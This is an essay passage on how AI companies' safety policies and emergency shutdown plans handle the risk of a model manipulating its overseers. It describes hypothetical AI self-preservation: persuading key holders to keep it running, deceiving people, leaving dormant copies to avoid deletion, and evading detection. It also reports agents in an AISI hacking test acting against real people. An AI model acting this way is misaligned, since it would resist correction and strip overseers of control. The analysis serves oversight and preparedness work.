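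A government could impose the rule on all companies at once, so that none lost customers by complying. It would have to do so before hospitals and banks came to depend on uninterrupted service. Even then, the rule would apply only to machines that enforce it, and a copy on a stolen computer would keep running without anyone's permission.

### Manipulation in company and government policy

Google and OpenAI both list manipulation among the severe risks of advanced AI, but mainly as something people might use an AI to do. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way likely to cause severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory.

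A decision about whether to shut down an AI would surely be a high-stakes context. But Google classifies the threshold as a misuse risk, together with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its safeguards on how people use a model therefore have to be adequate before outsiders get the model, but not before its own staff do. That makes sense as protection against malicious customers, but less sense if the danger is that the model influences its developers, who are normally the first people to talk to it.

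A separate part of the framework, on misalignment, does cover risky uses inside the company. Its criteria are whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. Persuading the overseers could arguably count as getting around oversight, but this part doesn't mention it.

Google also recommends only moderate protection against theft of highly manipulative models, partly because it expects harm to develop slowly and "social defenses" to work against large-scale misuse. This is plausible for propaganda aimed at millions of voters, since journalists and opponents have time to respond. But a few key holders making a decision within an afternoon would not have that protection.

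Google DeepMind (2026) tests for the threshold by measuring people's views before and after they talk with a model, which is sometimes explicitly instructed to manipulate them, and comparing the results with those of a group that used no AI. These tests are now part of its releases. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a full assessment of harmful manipulation, with independent outside testing, but its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on hacking and on weapons and none on manipulation.

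OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety policy and later partly restored it. An early version of the policy tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) left it out. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that the company would handle persuasion in other ways, including its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

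Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided, and that some praised the new policy's clearer categories. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the removal of persuasion and said that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is a doomed approach in general. This objection seems particularly strong for persuasion, because people who can't imagine an argument that would persuade them are poor judges of whether one exists.

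OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with a California law and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI has three danger levels for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it says its approach is at an early stage. It thinks watching for misuse after release may work better than testing models beforehand. Monitoring after release would come too late if a model influenced the people deciding whether to release it.

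OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes being unable to shut a model down. The company's danger levels for this risk depend on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive people and evade detection. They don't explicitly cover a model that works openly and persuades people to leave it on. According to CIO Dive, the California law requires developers to disclose how they manage risks, and the European code requires technical documentation that officials can review. Because of these rules, OpenAI's public documents address manipulation again, but the company has not yet set a threshold for it.

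A written policy is also a poor guide to how a company's models behave. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for harmful things such as joining extremist groups. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models nearly always refused, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Google had a manipulation threshold at the time and OpenAI did not, but Google's threshold concerns how well a model can manipulate people rather than how willingly it tries.

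### Plans for an emergency

Written plans for handling a loss of control are more developed than actual preparations. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses to accidents and to hostile systems. In an accident, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to intervene, automatic circuit breakers would stop the activity, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too quickly. Against a hostile system, people would authorize increasingly drastic steps, from isolating it to shutting down networks and finally cutting the power, even if the damage were catastrophic.

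Gruetzemacher argues that a fixed response may not be enough against a hostile system, because the system adapts to whatever people do. Every step against a misaligned superintelligence would then need a fresh human decision, which the superintelligence could try to influence. Automating the mildest measures, such as cutting one data center off from the internet, could at least give people time to decide about the rest.

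Gruetzemacher builds on work at RAND by Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater, who suggest designing security around physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence can't overcome. A hostile system would then have to rely on methods with a significant chance of failure or detection, which they say include persuading people. This view is more optimistic about people than premise 2, and it is right only if people recognize attempts to persuade them.

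People may also hesitate to order a shutdown because it would do great damage. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and backup power, so that leaders can order one without expecting a disaster. These preparations would weaken one of the best arguments a system could honestly make for staying on, and they would be useful even if nobody had to shut down an AI.

Early warning could give people more time. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven signs that people may be losing control of an AI, including manipulation of its operators. It defines warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when corrective measures no longer work. At level 4, incidents are widespread and may show several of the signs at once. The paper leaves concrete countermeasures to later publications, so a government that adopted the scale today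 would still have to decide what it must do at each level.

Responses to real incidents can be fast when the evidence is clear. On July 28, 2026, the security team at the UK's AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. Some of the agents in the test had been acting against real people and organizations. AISI declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of the discovery. But this was a relatively easy case, because the staff were stopping their own experiment and no hospital depended on it.

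After a successful shutdown, people must still decide when to switch things back on. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system may leave dormant copies on other devices, or use deception and persuasion to avoid being deleted. With the power out and shops running short of food, the people in charge would be under enormous pressure to believe that the danger had passed. They could require a minimum number of key holders to approve any restart, so that the system stayed off if too many of them had doubts, but they would have to keep to that rule as the shortages got worse.
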